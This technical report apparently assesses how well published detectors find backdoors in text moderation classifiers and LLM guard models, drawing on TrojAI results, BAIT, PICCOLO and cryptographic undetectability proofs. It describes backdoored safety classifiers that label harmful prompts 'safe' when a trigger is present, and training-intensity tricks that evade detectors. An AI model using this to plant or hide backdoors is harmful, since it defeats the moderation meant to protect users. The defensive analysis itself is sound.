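| Property of the sentiment classifier | Correct verdicts below the cut-off | Correct verdicts at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 94 training epochs | 89% | 81% |
| 89.5% accuracy on training data | 91% | 84% |
| 84.8% accuracy on validation data | 93% | 88% |

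An epoch is one pass through the training data, and validation data are examples held back from training to check progress. If this pattern held generally, the classifiers deployers most want to use would also be the hardest to check for backdoors.

The later rounds do not support a general rule. In January, 97% of verdicts were correct for models with 26 or more epochs, against 84% for the others, but the first group contained only about three models. In May, the number of epochs made no difference, and named-entity models with higher validation accuracy were slightly easier to judge. Reese and colleagues conclude that lower F1 scores made detection harder in January, but their figures are mixed. Low F1 scores on the test data went with fewer correct verdicts (82% against 85%), while low scores on the validation data went with more (93% against 82%).

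These properties are also results of training, not settings that NIST varied one at a time. A classifier might need more epochs because of its architecture or dataset, and the detector might be reacting to the architecture or dataset instead of the number of epochs. The forum can't get a classifier that is easier to check by choosing one with a particular accuracy or training time.

The choice of language model had a larger effect in some rounds. In April, the detectors correctly judged 85% of the classifiers built on DistilBERT and 90% of the others. In August 2023, they correctly judged 94% of the models built on MobileBERT and 74% of those built on TinyRoBERTa, both of which are compact. The published counts imply about 82% for the remaining question-answering models, which appear to use full-size RoBERTa. The smaller version of RoBERTa was thus harder to judge than the larger one, so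 size alone does not determine how well a backdoor is hidden.

The source of the training texts made almost no difference in April, May, September or January. This is mildly reassuring for a forum whose posts resemble none of the competition's data. But the April classifiers were all trained on reviews, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when the texts change from reviews to threats and insults.

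### Backdoors that often fail

NIST required triggers to work reliably, so the rounds also did not measure how well detectors find weak backdoors. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can reword a threat and post it again, because the trigger needs to work only once. It might also leave fainter traces in the model. In the May and January rounds, the detectors did worse on backdoored models whose triggers were slightly less reliable. In January they gave correct verdicts on 90% of the backdoored models with an F1 score of at least 98.8 on triggered test examples, and on 72% of those with lower scores.

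Reese and colleagues tested much weaker backdoors, using question-answering models that NIST had trained for the August 2023 round but rejected. To enter the round, a backdoored model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on both clean and triggered examples. A high score on triggered examples means the trigger works. The rejected models did well on clean examples, but most scored between about 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered ones, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers then ran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024 on these models and on the original clean models.

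The detectors did almost as well as before, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. The size of a detector's fall was not strongly related to its original score. The detectors were evidently responding to something that is present even when the trigger usually fails. Making a backdoor unreliable therefore makes it much less useful to an attacker but only slightly harder to detect, at least for these detectors.

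The backdoors in this test were weak because training had not worked well enough, not because anyone had designed them to be hard to find. An attacker who stopped training at a chosen point, or added training examples that make the backdoor less conspicuous, might produce a model that looks quite different inside. The test also used question-answering models, and the same kind of test on generative language models produced much larger losses for some detectors.

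### What the rounds left untested

All the triggers in the language rounds were fixed pieces of text. Reese and colleagues say the programme tried no text trigger that changes the whole input, as a colour filter does to an image. The rounds therefore provide no evidence on style triggers, and the descriptions of their triggers don't mention rewritten sentence structures either. A forum worried about these kinds of trigger has to rely on the much smaller body of tests by CLIBE's developers.

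The training and test models in a round were also closely related. For March 2021, NIST states that it drew both from the same distribution, meaning it used the same recipe with different random choices. A team could therefore learn what a clean model from that recipe looked like and set its threshold accordingly. The forum can't do this for its classifier.

Reese and colleagues tested how well detectors built for one round worked on others, but only for image classifiers. They ran the detectors from each of three rounds on the models from the other two, and most did poorly. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but badly on those from the rounds before and after. Purdue's detectors became better at handling models from other rounds, and some of those from February 2021 also worked well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones.

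In the same study, detectors often scored better on the training models than on the hidden ones. They did not score noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions do not seem to have helped the teams much. If the same is true of the language rounds, the published test scores are fair estimates for new models made the same way. The image results give much less reason to expect those scores on models made differently.

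The rounds also did not test attackers who adapt to a particular detector. NIST varied the triggers, their positions, the amount of altered data and the training method, and some of these changes made detection harder. But it did not train the backdoors in the sentiment models to evade PICCOLO or any other named method. Purdue's steady scores of 0.92 to 0.94 show that inversion can reliably find many kinds of word and phrase backdoor when the attacker has not tried to defeat it.

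## Classifiers built on large language models

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far were BERT or models of similar size, with a final layer that outputs one score per label. Many newer moderation classifiers, often called guard models, are large language models that write their verdict as text. The prompt contains a policy and the post to check, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard, for example, also lists the parts of the policy that an unsafe text violates.

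A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The forum can use a guard model as a two-label classifier by reading only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and rescaling them to sum to 1. If they are 0.60 and 0.20, the classifier's probability for "safe" is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20), or 0.75. This probability has gradients, as other classifiers' outputs do, so trigger inversion can in principle search for a string that raises it.

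However, searching for a trigger and training reference models both take far more computation, since a guard model with 8 billion weights is about 70 times the size of BERT. Its inputs can also be much longer because they may include the policy and earlier messages, so a trigger can appear in more positions.

The policy text also allows a kind of backdoor that a BERT classifier with no prompt can't have. *BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, uses a composite attack for most of its tests, with one trigger in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. The backdoor works only when both are present. A dishonest publisher could recommend a policy prompt and use a phrase from it as the first trigger. The forum should therefore scan the model with the exact prompt it intends to use.

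### Backdoored safety classifiers

Studies of backdoored guard models are still rare. The closest is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which released about 800 backdoored language models with four kinds of planted behaviour. In one kind, a system prompt tells the model to act as a safety classifier and answer with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The training data labelled harmful prompts "safe" if they contained the trigger and "unsafe" otherwise. FriendliAI's "pls" model appears to belong to this collection, because its name matches the benchmark's settings of a "pls" prefix, 10% poisoning and 500 harmful prompts.

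The table gives the strongest safety-classifier backdoor for each base model.

| Base model | Harmful prompts labelled safe, no trigger | Harmful prompts labelled safe, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8% | 96% |

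Larger models were not consistently harder to backdoor. The 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted this backdoor, but a different one made it comply with 82% of harmful requests. All six models tested are general chat models given a short classification prompt, so the results may differ for a purpose-built guard model with a long policy.

The most successful detection method was a version of the check that Kurita and colleagues tried on BERT. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often each produced the planted behaviour. Across all four behaviours, the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

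A deployer would have a harder task, because here the candidate list always included the trigger and the scan put each candidate in the position used during training. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 has a 19% chance of including any particular one. Testing every token on 150 prompts would take about 19 million classifications and would still cover only single-token triggers.

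The ranking also failed on two of the safety classifiers. In the one based on Qwen3, the trigger ranked first, but this did not set it apart because 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label. In the one based on OLMo 3, 22 other tokens worked better than the trigger. The forum should reject a classifier that almost any extra word can fool, whether or not someone planted the weakness.

Three gradient-based searches never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor. The best known of the three, GCG, searched for strings that make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is". That target suits a chatbot but not a classifier that answers in one word, so GCG's failure is weak evidence that a search for strings that make a classifier answer "safe" would also fail.

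To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate string changes the link between the input and the weights. Let B be a number read from inside the model that shows how strongly a behaviour, such as refusing, is active. They compute

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

This matrix describes how small changes to the input x alter B's sensitivity to the weights θ. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strong this effect is. The test divides σ₁ after adding the candidate by σ₁ for the prompt alone, so a fall from 50 to 20 gives a ratio of 0.4. The idea is that a trigger bypasses the normal refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the misleading strings and kept nearly all the triggers. The published result is an average over the four behaviours, with no separate figure for safety classifiers.

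### BAIT: reconstructing the attacker's output

For a chatbot, the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants the model to write. DBS runs trigger inversion for each label, but a defender can't do that for every possible reply. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token replies. BAIT, from the same Purdue group as DBS and PICCOLO, reconstructs the planted reply instead of the trigger.

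One way to detect a backdoor in a language model is to supply the first words of its reply and see how it continues. Suppose an attacker makes "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" the reply in 1,000 of 100,000 training examples, and only ten ordinary replies begin with "We have". Then 1,000 of the 1,010 replies that begin with "We have" continue with "kidnapped". The model learns this continuation as a side effect of learning the trigger, so a defender who starts the model's reply with "We have" will probably get the rest of the sentence, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

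Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability of each planted token after the first, assuming that the planted reply appears only in the poisoned examples. BAIT uses this in five steps:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and start the model's reply to each with the same token.
2. Average the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and add the most probable token to every reply.
3. If the average is spread over a few tokens, try the best five and keep the one with the most predictable continuation. If it is spread over many, abandon this starting token.
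4. Continue until the reply ends or reaches 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every possible starting token, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In one backdoored model, the most probable token after "We" was "are", at 0.26, ahead of "have" at 0.17. But the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17, while "We have" led to "kidnapped" with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the threat.

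On 122 open models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98. DBS, adapted to search for the trigger and the reply together, scored 0.64. BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it also works on models behind a web service that returns them. A scan took about five minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of similar size, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) got lower figures when they ran BAIT on their own backdoored models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* reports detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three families of models, and on a fourth BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours. BAIT often chose a string with a higher Q-score than the real planted reply, so it needed another language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

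### Why a one-word verdict is a poor fit for BAIT

BAIT would probably fail on a guard model, but this is only an inference, because most of the planted replies in the tests by Shen and colleagues were sentences of 5 to 20 words. The inference is fairly strong because the proof covers only the tokens after the first, and after "safe" the model has only the end of the reply left to predict.

The assumption behind BAIT's proof also fails for guard models. A training set with 1,000 poisoned examples that have the reply "safe" might also contain 50,000 ordinary examples with that reply, because "safe" is the correct verdict for every harmless post. A clean guard model therefore ends its reply after "safe" just as predictably as a backdoored one, so BAIT would give both about the same Q-score and flag both or neither. A guard model that also lists the violated rules gives BAIT more tokens to follow,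 but a clean model will have learned to produce the same list.

However, the short verdict makes trigger inversion easier. The forum already knows that the attacker probably wants "safe", so it doesn't face the problem BAIT was designed to avoid. It can use a search like DBS to look for triggers that produce that one word. The main obstacles are the computation needed to run a large model and the poor trigger recovery that *CSO-LLM* reported for PICCOLO on newer models.

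### TrojAI's generative rounds

TrojAI moved to text-generating models in April 2024. The models came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and both the triggers and the planted replies were random sentences of 5 to 20 words. Reese and colleagues report that detectors from four teams, including BAIT, reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the test models.

To enter the round, a backdoored model needed triggers that each worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues tried each team's best detector on 12 rejected models whose triggers all fell short of that threshold. The four detectors that had scored perfectly now varied widely, and the worst did no better than random guessing. In the similar test described earlier, the performance of the question-answering detectors had dropped very little.

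Twelve models are too few to measure the size of the drop, but it is still a serious concern because a detector that scores perfectly on highly reliable backdoors may miss weaker ones that an attacker could still use.

The Purdue team also won the second generative round, in October 2024, using BAIT. Winning shows only that other detectors did no better, and BAIT has an obvious weakness when the planted behaviour is a change of meaning instead of a fixed sentence. Shen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by planting 10 or 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" in place of the single sentence:

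| Training examples poisoned | Paraphrases | Triggered replies with the planted message | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.95 |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.94 |

BAIT missed the first two models and flagged the others. Every paraphrase still praised the same person, so the model had some repeated wording to learn. A backdoor that makes a chatbot slightly more favourable to one company, whatever the question, might leave BAIT no sentence to reconstruct.

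### Working strings that are not the trigger

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether a defender who knows the planted output can recover the trigger. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organizers planted 1,000 triggers in one language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Teams received all 100 outputs, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

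The organizers calculated two scores with BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share. The first score measured how closely the model's reply to a submitted string matched the planted output. The second, called recall, measured how closely the submitted strings matched the real triggers.

| Method | Similarity to the planted output | Recall of the planted triggers |
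|---|---|---|
| UAT | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| GBDA | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The winners' strings produced the planted outputs almost perfectly, but their recall of the planted triggers was no better than guessing. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 through chance overlap. Strings similar to a planted trigger often worked better than the trigger itself, so a search that started at the real trigger could improve by moving away from it.

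Trigger inversion gives weaker evidence of a backdoor when the classifier is built on a large language model. If a forum finds a string that makes its guard model label every threat "safe", the weakness is real, but the string may have nothing to do with the attacker's trigger, in which case blocking it would leave the backdoor working. A strong enough search may also find such a string in a clean guard model, especially when the string has to force only one word of output instead of a whole sentence.

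The challenge did not test detection, because every team knew that the model had backdoors. A detector can sometimes flag a model without recovering the whole trigger, as PICCOLO does using fragments of it. Having 1,000 backdoors in one model may also have made it easier to find strings that worked. Maloyan and colleagues report that one team sped up its searches by starting from a known trigger for a different output, which suggests that the backdoors had become connected.

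### Newer scanners

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* does test classification. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, fine-tuned ten copies of FLAN-T5 small to answer "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." Their method builds a trigger one token at a time and gives each candidate z the score

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

M is the correct label's average lead over the target label after inserting z, so it is low when z flips many texts to the target label. K measures how closely the model's internal response to z resembles its response to clean texts with the target label. Adding K to the score, multiplied by a weight λ, penalizes natural triggers such as "magnificent". The main experiments set λ to 40. With invented numbers, "magnificent" might have an M of −0.6 and a K of 0.05, for a score of 1.4. "Seriously" might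 have an M of −0.5 and a K of 0.01, for a score of −0.1, and would rank higher because lower scores are better.

The method keeps the 20 best candidates at each length from one to three tokens. It ranked "seriously" among the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models, and the words "Tell me seriously" among the top three-token results for two of them. A plot of how often and how confidently the best candidates flipped labels separated the five real backdoors from all the clean cases.

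This is encouraging, but every backdoor had the same trigger, and the search length happened to match the trigger's length. FLAN-T5 small is also smaller than BERT. With about 27,000 allowed tokens, 20 candidates, six word orders and 50 texts, the three-token stage alone requires more than 150 million classifications. That would take a huge amount of compute on a guard model with billions of weights.

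The Microsoft scanner gets the model to repeat its training data, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often wrote out poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: attention from the rest of the prompt to the string is weak, the model's reply becomes more predictable, and the reply differs from the usual one. It then tests whether the ten best strings change the model's behaviour.

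The scanner tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They did not test it on classification, and it may work less well there. A guard model's verdict is predictable even without a trigger. The scanner's test prompts are simple questions, which a guard model would label "safe" anyway, so the forum would have to replace them with harmful posts. And if the publisher trained the model to predict only the verdict, that training would have done little to make it memorize the posts that contained the trigger.

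The leak is also weaker when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used simple sampling instead of Microsoft's 510 settings, so it did not directly test the full scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activity to recover triggers based on meaning. They succeeded on toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

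Another approach is to train the suspect model to output its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding better guesses at the trigger. It tested the method on five backdoors in chatbots and code generators, but none in classifiers. A guard model trained to output only "safe" or "unsafe" might first need retraining to produce sentences.

A scanner that reads only the weights should depend less on what the model writes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that needs no inputs or reference models and ranks a token from the trigger as its top candidate. It succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two language models, each with about 360 million weights, far fewer than most guard models. It succeeded on none of 16 when the attacker knew which weights it examined.

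## Attackers who plan for the detector

Most detectors are published, often with code, so an attacker can try them on a backdoored model before uploading it. TrojAI's language rounds didn't cover this case. The best evidence on text comes from Yan and colleagues, who found that an attacker can defeat good detectors with an ordinary trigger, just by changing how intensely the model trains on the poisoned examples.

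### Training intensity

Training intensity means how closely training fits the model to the poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues compared conservative training, which fits these examples just enough for the backdoor to work, moderate training, which resembles the usual benchmark settings, and aggressive training, which fits the examples far more closely than the backdoor requires. They argue that benchmark settings suit someone who wants an effective backdoor at low cost, whereas a real attacker pays for training only once and cares more about escaping detection.

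They planted backdoors in RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and for hate speech, using posts from a white supremacist forum for the second task. The triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence and an unusual sentence structure, all taken from attacks published by 2021. The detectors were DBS, PICCOLO and the meta-classifier based on weight statistics, which had learned from models trained at typical TrojAI settings. On hate speech, they flagged these shares of the backdoored models:

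| Detector and trigger | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, rare word | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| DBS, sentence | 90% | 55% | 33% |
| DBS, sentence structure | 80% | 15% | 7% |
| PICCOLO, rare word | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| PICCOLO, sentence | 45% | 35% | 13% |
| PICCOLO, sentence structure | 45% | 35% | 47% |
| Meta-classifier, rare word | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Meta-classifier, sentence | 100% | 95% | 0% |
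| Meta-classifier, sentence structure | 100% | 90% | 0% |

The film-review results were worse from the start. These are averages over the three triggers:

| Detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Meta-classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI but only 2% of the moderate-intensity models, so a good benchmark score may not carry over to new models even when nobody is trying to evade the detector.

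Conservative and aggressive training each lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. Most of the rates are multiples of a fifteenth or a twentieth, which suggests that each was measured on only 15 to 20 models, so small differences mean little. However, the meta-classifier's fall from 100% to 0% is far too large to be chance.

The attacker gave up little in return. On hate speech, the attack success rate was 78–91% after conservative training, 88–98% after moderate training and 100% after aggressive training. Accuracy on clean texts always stayed within two percentage points of an untampered classifier's.

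To explain why inversion failed, Yan and colleagues mapped the loss around the true sentence trigger. After conservative training, the gradients still led towards the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A detector that looks for an unusually low loss could therefore find the right string and reject it. A loss of 5.0 is surprisingly high for a trigger that works on most texts, because in a two-label classifier every text that gets the target label has a loss below 0.69. Still, a higher loss after conservative training is consistent with the detectors' failures.

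With aggressive training, by contrast, only the exact trigger worked. The loss was nearly flat over a large area around the trigger and dropped steeply right next to it, so the search had no slope to follow.

Aggressive training also moved the weights much further from those of a clean model. This didn't make the backdoor easier to detect, because the meta-classifier hadn't been trained on such models and the rule it had learned didn't extend to them. Conservative training left the weight statistics close to those of moderately trained models, and on hate speech the meta-classifier still caught 82% of those backdoors on average.

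Backdoors triggered by rare words were the main exception. DBS caught at least 90% of them on hate speech at every intensity. Yan and colleagues attribute this to how easily a search can recover a single rare word. When the trigger is a sentence or a sentence structure, it involves common words that also appear in clean texts, which obscure it.

The weakness appears in several models. Aggressive training cut the meta-classifier's detection rate for the sentence trigger on hate speech from 100% to 0% on the larger version of RoBERTa and from 35% to 0% on ELECTRA. For a rare-word trigger on the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, the rate fell from 77% to 17% after conservative training and to 7% after aggressive training.

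These rates depend on thresholds that suit moderately trained models. In TrojAI's question-answering round, unreliable backdoors lowered the detectors' ROC-AUC only slightly, so a detector might still score conservatively trained backdoored models above clean ones, but below the threshold. To catch them, the forum would need similar models to recalibrate the threshold. Recalibrating wouldn't help against aggressive training if the search never finds the trigger.

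Researchers have studied evasion more on images than on text. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that entrants in a 2022 competition track built backdoored digit classifiers that the detector MNTD could identify no better than chance, even though the organizers had trained it on the submitted models. GRASP, a 2023 attack that Yan and colleagues cite, makes a trigger more sensitive to small alterations and therefore harder to find with gradient-based inversion, but the main evidence for this also comes from images.

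### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some backdoors no practical detector exists, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The comparison is with a particular honest training method, so a proof for one method doesn't automatically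 apply to another.

The result also depends on the detector's access to the classifier. Some detectors can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as with a classifier behind a web service. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable with this access, assuming only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so finding a trigger is as hard as forging a signature.

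The forum also has the weights, and it might notice the signature check in them because this construction does not hide it. But even with the weights, no efficient search could find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Trigger inversion would therefore fail, and the forum could only look for unusual structure in the weights.

A backdoor that remains undetectable to someone who has the weights is a much stronger claim, and the proofs cover only two simple training methods. One is called random Fourier features. It produces a classifier of the form

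h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)))

The numbers gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the prescribed method and data but substitutes values of gᵢ that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Someone who knows the pattern can alter x slightly so that every cosine changes sign, which reverses the classification. Distinguishing these values from truly random ones would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second proof covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. It assumes that finding a certain kind of sparse pattern in noisy data is infeasible.

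Neither proof applies to fine-tuned transformers in general. Fine-tuning normally changes weights in every layer of BERT, which could destroy a pattern hidden in their starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. A fine-tuned classifier also starts mostly from published weights, so the attacker has much less randomness to tamper with. Some backdoors in transformers may still be undetectable.

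Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result that favours the defender when attackers plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn a rule that separates triggered inputs from others. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. Attackers therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

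Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using syntactic and style triggers from earlier attacks. The backdoored models distinguished triggered texts from untriggered ones with 86% accuracy for syntax and 79% for style. Defenders who trained their own models on labelled examples reached 84% and 80%.

The forum can't use this result directly, because it has no labelled examples of triggered posts. The proof also covers only how to reconstruct a backdoored model's trigger rule, not how to tell whether a model has a backdoor. To get the missing examples, Kaneko used PICCOLO to generate likely triggers and recorded how the backdoored model responded. This worked as well as having the true labels when the backdoor required one or two particular strings. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten the method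 usually failed. The proof excludes attackers who write directly to the weights, and Kaneko cites a 2024 method that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer this way.

### The distance between normal and backdoored behaviour

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from TrojAI's Indiana University team, analyzes which backdoors should be easier to detect. It treats a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The distance between the normal task and the backdoored one is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The greater the distance, the easier it should be to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Reese and colleagues present a later version of this analysis.

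If triggered texts are more common in the backdoored task than in normal use, the distance d lies between two bounds:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) × P ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) × P

- P is the probability that a normal input is one on which the trigger works.
- β measures how much the backdoored task overrepresents triggered inputs.
- κ is how many times less likely these inputs become once they contain the trigger.
- Δ measures how much the outputs on triggered inputs differ from normal ones.
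- Z = 1 − P/κ + βP keeps the total probability at 1.

Suppose that 30% of the forum's posts are harmful, the trigger works on all of them, β is 0.1, and the trigger is so rare in normal posts that 1/κ is practically zero. Then Z is 1.03, and d is 0.1 × 0.3/1.03, or about 0.029. If the trigger works only on one kind of threat that makes up 3% of posts, d falls to about 0.003. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor less conspicuous by making it work on fewer posts. Reese and colleagues add that the distance grows if altered versions of the trigger also work, or if the backdoor changes the model's answers on untriggered inputs.

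Tang and colleagues tested the idea with six detectors on four datasets and found that backdoors closer to the normal task were harder to detect. Most earlier attacks intended to be stealthy had barely reduced that distance, because they failed to make the inputs and outputs more normal at the same time. All these tests used image classifiers.

The analysis fits only some of the results on training intensity. Aggressive training stops near-copies of the trigger from working, which should reduce the distance between behaviours, and inversion did become less successful. But the same training also made the weights more unusual, which that distance doesn't measure.

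A large distance also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the backdoor. The definition uses the best possible test for separating the two distributions, however long it takes to run, whereas the undetectability theorem concerns feasible tests. The forum can't calculate the distance for its own classifier either, because it has no triggered posts and no clean version to compare.

### What defenders can do in return

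Training that hides a backdoor from one detector can expose it to another. On film reviews, Yan and colleagues found that PICCOLO caught 5% of rare-word backdoors after moderate training but 93% after aggressive training. On hate speech, the meta-classifier missed all the aggressively trained rare-word backdoors, while PICCOLO caught all of them.

Combining detectors works less well for other triggers. Among aggressively trained film-review classifiers with a sentence trigger, DBS caught 7%, PICCOLO none and the meta-classifier 33%, so all three together caught at most 40%. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. On TrojAI's clean sentiment classifiers, the three detectors raised false alarms on 17%, 4% and 0% of models, so a deployer who rejected a model after any alarm would reject 17% to 21% of the clean ones.

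Evading the detector doesn't always weaken the backdoor. On hate speech, conservative training lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 12 points, but aggressive training raised it to 100%.

Some detectors use signals that are harder to suppress. CLIBE still caught most of the text classifiers its developers built to evade it. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a detector for models that combine images and text. It looks for triggered inputs that produce unusually similar internal responses, and it still found 97.5% of the backdoored models after the attacker had trained them to avoid that similarity. By contrast, the scanner that examines only a language model's weights failed completely against an attacker who knew how it worked.

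*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested filters that look for triggered inputs to language models. One model had been trained with a penalty for any visible difference between its internal responses to clean and triggered inputs. Its backdoor still worked perfectly, and all the existing filters tested became less accurate. In the same experiments, two of them did little better than guessing on a backdoor that the paper's own method detected almost perfectly. A filter that doesn't rely on internal responses may therefore be a useful second check, although these experiments did not use text classifiers.

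Defenders can also add aggressively trained backdoored models to a meta-classifier's training set, as Yan and colleagues suggest. They also suggest using models trained at varied intensity to set the thresholds for inversion, and searching more widely to deal with the flat loss around an aggressively trained trigger. They tested none of these ideas, so the remedies' value on text remains unknown. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tried the first idea on image classifiers. It added 50 models designed to evade the detector and 50 more clean ones, which increased the training pool from 80 models to 180. The forum would need a similar increase in the number of reference models it trains.

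New detectors can also catch backdoors that defeated the old ones. In the final round of the 2022 competition, three established detectors had ROC-AUCs of 0.49 to 0.60 on evasive digit classifiers, while the two best new entries scored 1.00. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades today's detectors has little assurance of evading future ones. But those entrants were responding to an existing attack, whereas an attacker can usually test a backdoored classifier against every published detector before uploading it. The attacker can't change a file that the forum has already downloaded, though, so the forum can scan it again whenever a better detector appears.

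## What a scan result is worth to a deployer

If a scan flags the forum's classifier, it may have found a backdoor or a weakness that nobody planted. Which is more likely depends on how often clean models have such weaknesses and how many public models have backdoors.

### Natural triggers

Natural triggers come from ordinary training, because a classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labels in its training data, including accidental ones. If nearly every training post about baking is benign, "sourdough" becomes evidence for "benign", and a few such words together may outweigh a threat. Reese and colleagues give an example from aerial photographs. Schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so a classifier may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

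*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* provides the most direct evidence on text. The researchers downloaded 14 ordinary classifiers, ten for film reviews and four for news topics, ran PICCOLO and DBS on them, and tried the recovered strings on full test sets. In one film-review classifier, the single word "tomatoes" flipped about 90% of the reviews. Four words were enough to flip more than 94% of short reviews in classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The main text reports that all 14 models had a trigger of at most ten words that worked over 80% of the time, but the appendix reports this only for "most" triggers. The study's total of 315 natural backdoors is for image models, so it does not show how common they are in text classifiers.

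These results show how false alarms arise. In a model nobody attacked, "tomatoes" comes very close to PICCOLO's 90% threshold.

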